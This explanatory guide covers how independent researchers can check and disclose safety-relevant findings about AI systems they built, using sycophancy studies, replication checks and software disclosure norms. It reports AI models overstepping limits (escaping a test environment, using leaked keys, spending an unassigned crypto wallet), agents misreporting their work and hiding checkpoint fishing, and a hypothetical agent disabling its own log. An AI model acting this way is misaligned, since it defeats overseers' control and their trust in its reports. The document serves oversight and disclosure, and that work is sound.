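# How independent researchers should handle safety-relevant findings about their own AI systems

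## What is the problem, and why is there no standard procedure for it?

An independent researcher does AI research without a post at a university, company or institute that vouches for the work. Many are hobbyists, or programmers working in the evenings. They can now build quite capable AI systems at home, and sometimes one of them comes to believe that such a system shows something dangerous. For example, it may have hidden its actions from its user, or a small change in training may have made it alarmingly good at something. A safety-relevant finding is evidence that an AI system, or a method for building one, could cause serious harm or escape its maker's control. A risk report is an account of such a finding sent to someone who might act on it, though AI companies also use the phrase for the assessments they publish of their own models.

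An independent researcher has no standard procedure to follow. Software security has one for product flaws, and the large AI laboratories have internal ones, but both depend on things that a person working alone lacks. Most of the claims independent researchers send are probably mistaken and a few may matter, but someone reading a stranger's email can rarely tell which.

### What one person can build

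Independent researchers nearly always start from a large language model (LLM) that someone else trained, because the computing needed to train one from scratch costs too much. An LLM is trained on text and can answer questions, write code and work as an agent, which means it takes actions on a computer by itself.

One way is to modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. This is often done by fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of chosen examples. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap may be a little larger than that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests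 but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The biggest open-weight models need more than a home computer, but Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to the benchmarks.

A home-built system is therefore rarely stronger in raw ability than models the big laboratories examined months ago. This should lower confidence in claims that such a system can do something no model has done before. It matters less for claims about what happens when someone trains a safeguard away or connects a model to tools in a new way.

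The other way is to build an agent around a commercial model without changing the model itself. In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published a weekend project, later renamed OpenClaw, that could manage a calendar, sort email, run scripts and browse the web. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that it later gained 25,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in one day on the code-sharing site GitHub. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, explains that security experts worried because the agent decides for itself when to use its tools and how to chain them together, so a small mistake in its permissions can grow into a large one. One of those experts, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, nonetheless gave a good reason to listen to hobbyists. He was glad they had tried this before big companies did, because their experiments could teach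 everyone a lot about how such systems fail.

One person can also run many experiments. In March 2026 VentureBeat described "autoresearch", a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent receives a training script and a fixed budget, typically five minutes on one graphics processor. It rewrites the code, runs the training, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text held back from training. Otherwise it reverts the change and tries another. The agent ran 126 experiments in one night. A researcher could get a new training method this way overnight, and might understand it less well than if they had run the experiments by hand.

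### Four kinds of finding

What the researcher should do depends heavily on what sort of thing they have found. These examples are invented:

- **A danger in one's own system.** A programmer asks a home-built agent to tidy up a server and discovers that it has switched off the log of its own actions.
- **An inherited fault.** A student fine-tunes an open-weight model to write recipes and notices that one odd phrase makes it ignore its safeguards, just as the phrase does in the original download.
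- **A dangerous method.** A hobbyist stumbles on a cheap training trick that lets small models work unsupervised for twice as long.
- **A general argument.** A retired engineer writes forty pages to show that any AI trained on human approval must eventually learn to deceive.

A researcher who finds a danger in their own system is the person who most needs to know about it, and can turn the system off. Other people need to know if they have a copy or if the system has had access to their machines or accounts. If neither is true and nobody is likely to build a similar system, the researcher may not need to tell anyone.

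A fault inherited from an upstream model concerns first the company or group that provides the model, then everyone else who builds on it. The provider can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so those people need a warning too.

A researcher can easily confuse an inherited fault with one they introduced. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless. The student with the recipes could have caused a fault without changing anything that looked like a safety feature, and would then be blaming the provider for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, so a report that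 amounts to "I removed the safeguards and the model became unsafe" gives the provider very little to act on.

A dangerous method has no provider who could fix it. Some people could use the news to check the method or prepare a defence, but a wide audience also includes people who would use the method itself. Writers on the subject call this an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. A general argument rarely carries this risk. The retired engineer has nothing to contain and no particular person to warn. The forty pages belong in open debate, where people who know the earlier arguments can judge whether these add anything. Sending them to a company's security inbox will probably accomplish nothing.

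Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. The agent that switched off its log might have done so because of the commercial model it runs on, the programmer's own code, or a carelessly worded instruction to remove unnecessary processes. Until the programmer knows which, it isn't clear whom to tell, or whether to tell anyone.

### What a laboratory has

Laboratories also find alarming behavior in their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal security test had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* opens with this incident. A laboratory in this position has lawyers, a security team to contain the system, and colleagues who can rerun the test.

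It also has some settled way of deciding. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. On publication, The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers before release.

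At each of these steps, somebody who didn't make the discovery has to look at it. That doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisers, and The Next Web's headline criticizes vetting for holding back useful science. A person working alone must find each of these helpers separately, pay for the lawyer, and decide whether to publish, quite possibly in the same week that the result frightened them.

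For publication, the usual substitute is a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science is arXiv. It is free to use, but a newcomer may need an established arXiv author to endorse them for a subject area. Staff and volunteer moderators then check that each submission is on topic and of scholarly interest, and they accept it, move it to another category or reject it. They don't peer-review it, so a paper's presence on arXiv is no evidence that its claims are true.

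They are also very busy. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, along with almost 9,000 support tickets. Physics Today reports about 300 volunteer moderators, so an even split would have given each about 135 papers that month. Submissions rose to about 42,000 in October despite a new cap on submissions per author (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

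### When the finder is also the maker

Software security is the obvious place to borrow a procedure from. *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps handle reports of software flaws, names the parties involved. A finder identifies the flaw, and a reporter notifies the vendor, who made or maintains the product. A deployer has to install the repair, and sometimes a coordinator helps the others work together. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. It exists largely because the finder, who knows about the flaw, is usually not the vendor, who can fix it.

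CERT/CC notes that one party often plays several roles. The independent researcher plays nearly all of them: finder, reporter, vendor and, if the system is running, deployer. The disclosure custom mainly serves to get the news to whoever can fix the problem, and here that person already knows.

A vendor who receives a bug report normally tries to reproduce the bug, and has every reason to hope it does not exist. When independent researchers find a problem in a system they built themselves, nobody else has the job of checking the finding. A laboratory that finds a problem in its own system can give the building and the checking to different employees.

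People are trying to adapt the software model to AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and judged AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" its software counterpart. It found that researchers who come across a flaw "often do not know what or where to report". Four of the 12 systems, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, take reports only about the company's own products. The other eight take reports about any AI system, so they don't strictly exclude a home-built one.

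It still fits the hobbyist's case badly. Longpre and colleagues are concerned with deployed systems, and they define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A home-built agent may have one user and no policy. The case closest to the hobbyist's is a flaw that passes from one model to another through fine-tuning, and they leave that to future work.

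### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can err by reporting a danger that isn't real or by keeping quiet about one that is, and the two errors harm different people.

The burden of a false alarm falls mostly on the recipients, who spend hours checking it, and on anyone whose better-founded report is behind it in the queue. The researcher may lose some credibility. The people best able to check a claim have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes professional testers who sometimes get days instead of weeks to examine a new model, often through a single connection, shared with other testers, that limits how much they can run. Coordinators of software flaws also have limited capacity, as CERT/CC acknowledges, and have to choose which cases to take.

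A researcher loses nothing by staying silent, at least at first. The harm falls on whoever the danger eventually reaches, and they may never learn that somebody knew. Even researchers who aren't afraid to report a finding may not follow through. CERT/CC warns that starting a disclosure process can set off a long series of events, and that some finders lack the time or money to see it through. Someone with a day job may send one email, get no answer and give up.

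Researchers and the people who receive their reports can disagree about whether a report is worth assessing, even when both have calculated correctly. Suppose one report in a thousand describes a real danger that nobody else has noticed, and a competent person needs two hours to assess each report. To the researcher, two hours of a stranger's time seems trivial compared with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing something terrible. But the recipient, who gets all thousand reports, has to spend about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to find the one that matters.

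The true proportion could be much better or much worse than that, and AI has probably made the sorting harder. Boboris points out that before AI tools there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that nobody is sure where that limit is now. The same is presumably true of risk reports. A long, tidy document with charts used to be weak evidence that its author had put in some work, but a chatbot can now produce one in minutes. The recipient has only the document to judge from, while the researcher can run the system again.

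## How can a researcher tell whether the finding is real?

The researcher can run the system again, which is their main advantage over everyone they might write to. Many people instead ask the chatbot that helped them build the system, which tells them that they have found something important.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a short guide for people in this position. Its pseudonymous author had noticed more and more people who believed they had made a scientific breakthrough with an LLM, and thought very few of them had. The guide is a good place to start, but it covers science in general, so findings about a home-built AI system need some extra checks.

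### Warning signs

eggsyntax lists things that tend to be true of people in this trap. An LLM has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a conversation of more than eight turns or with its memory of the user switched on. It has probably done some of the work too, such as the code or the mathematics. The person has published no peer-reviewed research in the area, which is often physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, or several of these at once. The write-up contains newly coined terms and words like "recursive" and "emergent". The LLM may have called the person brilliant, assured them that they aren't crazy, or told them that their doubts show how sound the idea is. And the experts they wrote to haven't answered.

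Many of these signs describe nearly every independent AI researcher, including those whose findings are real. Someone who fine-tunes models in the evenings has probably used an LLM to write code, has probably never published, and can expect no reply from experts. The signs about how the LLM talks are more useful, because a researcher can get a real result without a chatbot assuring them that they're sane. eggsyntax treats matching the signs only as a reason to do the checks, and adds that an LLM's involvement isn't in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

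### How a flattering chatbot misleads its user

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to go along with what its user seems to believe, often at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how it can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well.

Suppose a person has seen some data, d₀, and settled on a hypothesis. If an unbiased source then gave them enough examples drawn from the world, they would reach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives them an example, d₁, of the kind they would expect to see if their hypothesis were true. They don't know this, so they count it as fresh evidence. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over all the hypotheses people might bring and all the examples they might get back, belief in any hypothesis h does not change: E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀). As a group, these people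 learn nothing, even though each of them grows more certain of what they believed at the start.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot supplied a new sequence each round. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed but has learned very little. When the sequences were chosen at random, regardless of the person's guess, 29.5% of people found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did. The results were similar with a chatbot told to confirm every guess, both in how few people found the rule and in how much their confidence rose. The puzzle took only five minutes, and a researcher who has spent months on a finding may behave differently, but probably won't be more detached.

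Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic only partly protects a researcher from being misled by one. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. When the chatbot flattered every time, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues point out that Allan Brooks, who wrongly believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

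People who get a critical answer from a new model naturally want to show it to the original model. eggsyntax warns strongly against this, because an LLM that has fooled someone once will probably do it again by explaining the criticism away. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) suggests how that happens. In its experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions and were then shown a conflicting answer. They accepted that answer more often when a user presented it as a rebuttal than when they judged both answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept it when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to the wrong conclusion.

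The old chatbot has a long conversation history showing what the researcher hopes for, and it can produce detailed reasoning in seconds. If the researcher gives that reasoning to the new model as a rebuttal, it is the kind of message that makes models back down. Both models then agree with the researcher, though nobody has tested anything. Kim and Khashabi used models from 2025, and newer ones may back down less. An easy alternative is to test each criticism.

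### The three steps

eggsyntax advises researchers to give a document describing their work to a leading LLM that has never discussed it, preferably from a new account. Using the suggested prompt, they request a careful critical analysis of whether the project is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this is real research or the work of someone who has been fooled. They don't say that the project is their own. Before seeing the answer, they should also decide how much weight to give it.

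There is some evidence that these details matter. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier conversation often makes a model more sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier study in which opinions stated in the first person led to more sycophancy than similar opinions stated in the third person.

The prompt is far from foolproof. A commenter on the post tried it on a draft essay about aging that they called "crank-flavored". Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty. The post's author has since dropped Gemini from the recommended models. Newer models are probably much better at this. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors the best LLM checker caught in papers evaluating government policies rose from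 about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. That improvement is a good reason to do this step, which takes a few minutes, although a checker that reads only the document can't see what its author left out.

A researcher should state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that would expose it if it were false, and preregister the prediction by publicly recording it and the planned analysis before collecting any data. For example, suppose a programmer's home-built agent switched off the log of its own actions. The programmer might predict that the agent will do so in at least 8 of 20 fresh runs, and that the same agent built on a different model will do so in at most one. If the original agent does it only twice in 20 runs, the prediction has failed and the programmer can't lower the threshold afterwards, though they should still fix the agent.

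**A short public write-up** should contain the simplest possible statement of the hypothesis, links to the preregistration and raw data, and one sentence on why the result matters. eggsyntax notes that telling scientists at length how important a result is makes them less likely to take it seriously. Someone who has found a dangerous method should first decide whether to publish at all. The same write-up works just as well in a private email.

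### What a pass is worth

Suppose again that one claim in a thousand is real, and that a check passes 90% of real claims and 5% of false ones. These numbers are only illustrative. Starting with 100,000 claims, this is what remains:

| Stage | Real claims | False claims | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one pass | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| After two independent passes | 81 | 250 | 24% |
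| After three independent passes | 73 | 12 | 85% |

So a claim that has passed one fairly good check is still almost certainly false. The check caught 95% of the false claims, but there were so many that the ones it missed outnumber the real claims by about 55 to 1. Even under the more generous assumption that one claim in a hundred is real, a claim that passed would have only about a 15% chance of being real.

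The 24% in the third row depends on the two checks making mistakes independently, and two LLMs don't. The models learned from much of the same text, and their developers trained them in similar ways to please users. They also read the same document, so if it doesn't mention that the test questions were in the training data, neither model can notice. If half of the false claims that got past the first model also got past the second, a claim that passed both would have about a 3% chance of being real.

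Asking more models can make matters worse. If five models were to err independently, each with a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would accept it, and a researcher who keeps asking until a model agrees will remember that one. An experiment is a better second check because its outcome depends on the system, not on how persuasively someone has described it.

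### When an AI agent ran the experiments

An experiment loses much of that value if an AI agent designed it, ran it and wrote it up, and the researcher read only the write-up. Two studies from 2026 examined what agents produce under these conditions.

In the first, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a better way of training a model further. It compared their methods with a recent human technique that neither had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and that Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

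The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would eventually look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' mechanisms in detail, although these had very little effect, and barely credited the existing work the models drew on. A hobbyist who read only those write-ups could easily conclude that they had a powerful new training method and start worrying about whom to warn.

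Agents in the second study had a different fault, which was drawing large conclusions from weak tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. But one agent tried a few signals from inside a model, saw them fail, and argued that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

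The agents also had AI reviewers to consult. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for work that the human experts rejected outright. It raised many of the same objections as the experts, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. One outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

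Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team's leaders also acknowledge in a plain-language summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. Still, a rerun of one project with a different model and software produced much the same failures.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes similar results from an April 2026 study of 619 chemistry reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of tasks and changed their output in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. The study didn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and might do better. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports problems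 in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, though that count depends heavily on what the assessors call a problem.

### Checking an AI system

The easiest useful test is to compare the system with a baseline. The student whose recipe model ignores its safeguards when given one odd phrase can try that phrase on the model as originally downloaded and learn within minutes whether the fault was already there. With an agent, it helps to change one part at a time: the model, then the instructions, then the scaffold (the code that connects the model to its tools). If logging still turns off with a different model, the first model is probably not the cause.

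Comparisons with a baseline should also be fair. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave a baseline the same training budget as its own method, and the result overturned the main claim of the agent's paper.

Repeated runs matter because LLMs choose their words partly at random. A single alarming run shows that a behavior can happen, but is little evidence of how often it does. Clean runs are also weaker evidence than they look. If the baseline shows no misbehavior in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

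A researcher who tries many things and keeps the best can mistake luck for a real improvement. Karpathy's overnight agent made 126 attempts to improve its training script. If every change had been useless, and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about six would have looked like improvements. The remedy is to rerun the best change a number of times chosen in advance and report every new run.

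The next step is to check for mundane causes. A crash in the logging program, for example, could explain the missing log. One commenter who builds AI research agents instructs them to assume that any surprising result is a bug and to keep debugging until they find it, which is a good rule for people too.

The measuring code can also be wrong, even when careful people maintain it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined two public rankings of AI agents. On one customer-service test, a general-purpose agent seemed to trail a specialized one by 13 points. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only about half of its attempts were graded and the rest were recorded as failures. Grading the remaining attempts closed the gap. A hobbyist whose modified model seems to fail all its safety tests should first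 count how many of them the grader scored.

Leaked test data is another common cause of false findings, especially when a training trick seems to make a small model much more capable, because the model may have seen the answers. Owen and Bye ran into this when newer models came out while they were still writing up their results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on their task with a method based on the human technique. It had apparently memorized that technique, and its output didn't cite the source. A researcher can remove most of the doubt by writing a few dozen new test questions by hand, which takes an evening.

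All of this requires reading the raw logs, because an agent's summary of its own work is a poor substitute. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 agents that were asked to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Logs can also attribute actions to the wrong source. One of the archives that Liu checked recorded the grading software's actions as the agent's own. A programmer who believes that an agent switched off its log should check that the agent, not another script on the server, issued the command.

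Asking the agent why it acted as it did is probably useless. A question like "Were you trying to hide from me?" suggests a hypothesis, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with it.

The last check is whether a stranger can replicate the finding using only the files and instructions. An article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), describes a project called SAI that tried to reproduce the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. SAI reran 105 papers in full, and only 8 had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. Many attempts failed because files were missing or code wouldn't run, and some papers relied on public models that had since gone offline. Researchers should therefore record exactly which model version they used. The typical paper also cost about $8,900 to reproduce. A stranger is unlikely to spend that much checking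 an unknown researcher's work, so the finding should be reduced to the smallest demonstration that still shows it.

A successful replication shows that the behavior happens, but not that it is new. To check for novelty, researchers can follow one commenter's useful suggestion and ask an LLM to search for earlier work, rather than ask it whether the idea is novel. Models are much more likely to call an idea novel than to report that a search found nothing.

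### Objections to the checks

In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner objected that its second step describes the version of science taught in school. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and find simpler explanations for known results. Steiner thought that people who believed they had a breakthrough might see these standards as a way to win the argument against them. Steiner thought it would be better to ask whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to others.

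eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the step. Many of the claims they had read were vague descriptions that couldn't predict anything, and if the post admitted that science can sometimes do without a falsifiable hypothesis, readers who had been fooled would assume that theirs was one of those cases.

For findings about an AI system, eggsyntax's argument is stronger than Steiner's. "This agent switches off its log" is a claim about what a program does, and a researcher can nearly always turn such a claim into a numerical prediction. Steiner's objection applies much better to general arguments, like the retired engineer's forty pages on deception, which no single experiment could settle.

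Another commenter was deep in an LLM-supported project in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, when the post appeared. They recognized themselves in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated", but half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply to them and carried on "with a spectre of dread". The experts they wrote to never replied. They eventually decided to write something for peer review, since reviewers would at least have to read it. They pointed out that Darwin worked largely by observation and careful reasoning, and warned that the post could discourage people with sensible ideas, but they shared the author's reluctance to offer readers a way out.

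The author had earlier answered a similar worry, about discouraging a future Richard Feynman. They called the idea horrifying but said that, in their experience, LLMs given the prompt still tend to give a project the benefit of the doubt. This is only partly reassuring, because the same leniency lets false claims through and doesn't help someone who gave up after reading the list of signs. Even with the illustrative numbers above, two checks together turn away 19 of every 100 true claims, so a researcher whose claim fails a check should find out why before dropping the work.

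A third commenter doubted that anyone inexperienced enough to fall for the flattery could do meaningful new research with an LLM. eggsyntax thought this went too far, and events a year later support that view. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. He then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

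Ciphers suit this way of working because a wrong solution to a long message almost always produces gibberish. If a check passes only one false claim in a million, a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true becomes about 99.9% likely to be true after passing once. Few safety findings can be tested that reliably. The closest equivalent is probably a script that a stranger can run in ten minutes to reproduce the result in the log.

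## Which disclosure conventions still apply when the finder built the system?

A software security researcher with a script that reproduces a flaw knows roughly what to do next, because coordinated disclosure has existed for decades. When the researcher also built the system, some disclosure rules lose their purpose, and the researcher has to do the vendor's work alone.

### How coordinated disclosure works

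The finder first sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report and does triage, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. The vendor then writes a fix, or patch, and releases it to users. The finder keeps quiet in the meantime. When this embargo ends, the finder, the vendor or both publish an account of the flaw and explain how to get the patch.

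If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and then contact the vendor. CERT/CC typically shows the finder and the vendor a draft of its public notice one or two weeks before publication. Anyone who asks for this help accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its own site.

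An embargo needs an end date, or a slow vendor could extend it indefinitely. The table compares CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software.

| Policy | Time allowed for a fix | When details become public |
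|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | At 45 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero, most flaws | 90 days | 30 days after the fix, or at day 90 if there is none |
| Project Zero, flaws that attackers already use | 7 days | 30 days after the fix, or at day 7 if there is none |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Usually only once the vendor agrees |

All of these are somewhat flexible. CERT/CC publishes sooner if a flaw is especially serious, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Project Zero may give 14 extra days to a vendor whose patch is nearly ready. OpenAI may publish without consent if, for example, the vendor can't be reached or attackers are already using the flaw.

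### The dispute over when to publish

Supporters of full disclosure want to publish everything immediately, because users who know about a flaw can protect themselves and attackers may already know about it. When CERT/CC adopted its 45-day limit in 2000, the security trainer Alan Paller told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. Google (2010) used a milder version of this argument to support a 60-day limit, which it later raised to 90. It argued that past a certain point, users are better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it.

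Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that most users can't do much without a patch, while attackers can use the details immediately. In the strict form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decides when to publish. CERT/CC agrees that premature announcements are a concern but doesn't favor silence. In its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to disclose often publish anyway to force the vendor to act.

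The best evidence on deadlines comes from Google Project Zero, whose researchers have worked with and without them. Before adopting deadlines, they had let vendors set the timing for over a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, under the deadline policy, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time. A hobbyist shouldn't expect the same result, because Project Zero has Google's name behind it. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of its success may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

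Project Zero's defense of publishing unfixed flaws is less convincing for AI. The team argues that publishing them barely helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one part of an attack and turning that into a working attack takes a lot of skill. But anyone can type the odd phrase that makes the student's recipe model ignore its safeguards.

### Testing each step on a home-built system

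A programmer whose agent switched off its own log has no reason to send themselves a private report or acknowledge receiving it. They should still triage the finding, with help from a second person. OpenAI has a security engineer review every report on other people's software before it goes out, and if an engineer found the flaw, another engineer reviews the report. The programmer can get some of the benefit of this review by asking a competent friend to run the script and judge how serious the result is.

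The biggest difference between software flaws and model flaws may be how they are fixed. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but no single line causes a model's tendency to conceal things. More training might remove the behavior in the situations the programmer tests but leave it in others. Software also has flaws that nobody can repair, and CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a section called "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix".

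OpenAI has mostly done this with its own models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) lists the company's response to a series of incidents: tighter security controls, no live internet during training or evaluation, better grading of model behavior, and wider monitoring. All of these except the grading, which affects what a model learns, limit the damage a misbehaving model can do or help staff notice the misbehavior. The programmer could likewise send the log to a second machine that the agent has no permission to change. The agent may still try to switch off logging, but the attempt will be on record.

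An embargo gives the vendor a limited time to fix a problem before the finder publishes it. Researchers who built the system themselves have no such deadline, and nobody will notice if they never finish the fix. It would help them to set their own deadline in writing, perhaps 45 days ahead, by which they will either have dealt with the problem or have told the people still exposed to it. If someone else is in danger now, researchers shouldn't wait for that date.

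Inherited faults fit the ordinary disclosure procedure most closely, but hundreds of models fine-tuned from one original may share the same fault. Willis (2025), announcing a trial for Project Zero, describes a similar "upstream patch gap" in software, where a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't adopted it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The trial is still running. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker, last updated on 3 November 2026, lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

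The student could do much the same by sending the phrase privately to the provider and telling other users only that a certain version has a safeguard fault. This is riskier than in software. Everyone assumes that a large program has flaws, so hearing about one more helps an attacker little. But a notice that some phrase defeats a particular model might lead people to search for it, and trying thousands of phrases on a downloaded model takes little compute.

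A fault in many models could also justify a longer embargo. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers. That was one of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases. But extra time helps only if someone can use it to fix the problem. The provider of an open-weight model can release a corrected version and warn people, which shouldn't take 216 days.

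When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that the vendor no longer considers it a security problem. That works for minor flaws, but a provider's refusal to act doesn't make a dangerous one safer to publish.

For the hobbyist's cheap training trick, an embargo has no natural end, and the decision is whether to publish it at all.

### The vendor's duties

What remains is the vendor's work, most of which is urgent and rather dull.

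The builder should first stop the system or disconnect it from the network. Disconnecting the machine is usually better than shutting it down immediately, because a shutdown erases anything held only in memory. If the agent is deleting files, stopping it matters more than preserving memory. The builder should also look for scheduled jobs, rented servers and other copies, which may keep running after the main program has stopped.

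The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it into other services. This has to include every credential the agent could have read, because agents don't always keep to the ones they were given. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models searched public code for leaked access keys and used one. Changing the passwords from a different computer is safer, in case the agent can still see the screen or the clipboard.

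Deleting the system, as a frightened builder may want to do, would destroy the evidence, including anything that could have shown that the alarm was false. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers should keep for incident investigators. It also explains that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, can help identify the cause. Forlini gives the example of an OpenAI model that, during a test, paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. A log of its actions alone would have shown only the payment, but its chain of thought shows that it questioned whether it had permission and then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

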